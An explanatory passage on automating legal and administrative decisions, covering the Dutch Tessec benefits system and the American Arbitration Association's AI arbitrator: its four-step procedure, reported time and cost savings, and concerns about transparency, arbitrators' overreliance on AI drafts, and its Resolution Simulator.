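Some of the most relevant evidence for automation comes from programs that were not trained to predict decisions. In the late 1980s, Dutch officials began using Tessec, a knowledge-based system that helped them decide applications for social benefits. A study of its use measured the quality of the decisions rather than the program's ability to predict them. Prakken reports that 34 of 50 cases contained errors before Tessec was introduced and 18 of 50 afterwards. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, though other changes at the office may have contributed.

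### Small disputes and the AAA's AI arbitrator

The argument for automation is strongest when a full hearing would cost more than the dispute is worth. If a €2,000 claim has an 80% chance of success before a judge and the claimant can't recover the €1,500 in legal costs, suing gains the claimant €100 on average. If an automated procedure cost €300 and mistakes cut the chance of success to 70%, the average gain would be €1,100. The less accurate procedure is better for this claimant, but a cheap procedure that wrongly favoured claimants would be unfair to the people they sue.

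Consent strengthens the argument, because the parties can choose to accept a higher risk of error in return for speed. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute, and the decision is called an award. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs private dispute resolution, offers this choice through an AI arbitrator, which became available in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that the tool was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards and was the first that a major arbitration institution had used to generate awards.

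The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page says the service now covers commercial cases too, and that both parties have to opt in. It works as follows:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence.
2. The AI summarises them, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The AI analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
4. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

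The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, the association projects that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That 40–50% reduction is about twice what it has reported so far. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right.

An article from The Verge, excerpted in beSpacific's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, includes an argument for such tools that an AI could always show its work. Under the AAA's procedure, the parties see only part of that work. They can check the summaries for errors such as a misread invoice, but they don't see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the human arbitrator changed.

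Travers Smith, another law firm, suggests that parties would want to know whether the arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. Publishing this would help, but a low rate of changes could mean either that the drafts are good or that arbitrators accept them too easily. The association could find out which by having a second arbitrator decide a random sample of cases without the draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian court decision that set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such overreliance when the award contains no obvious errors.

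The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also uses the technology for forecasting. Its Resolution Simulator, announced in March 2026, gives one party a simulated decision early in a dispute. The AAA insists that helping to resolve a dispute and helping one party to evaluate it are separate services. But the same system powers both, so a party could settle because of a simulated award and never learn what a human arbitrator would have decided. The system would also be learning from its own output if the AAA later trained it on awards it had helped to draft.
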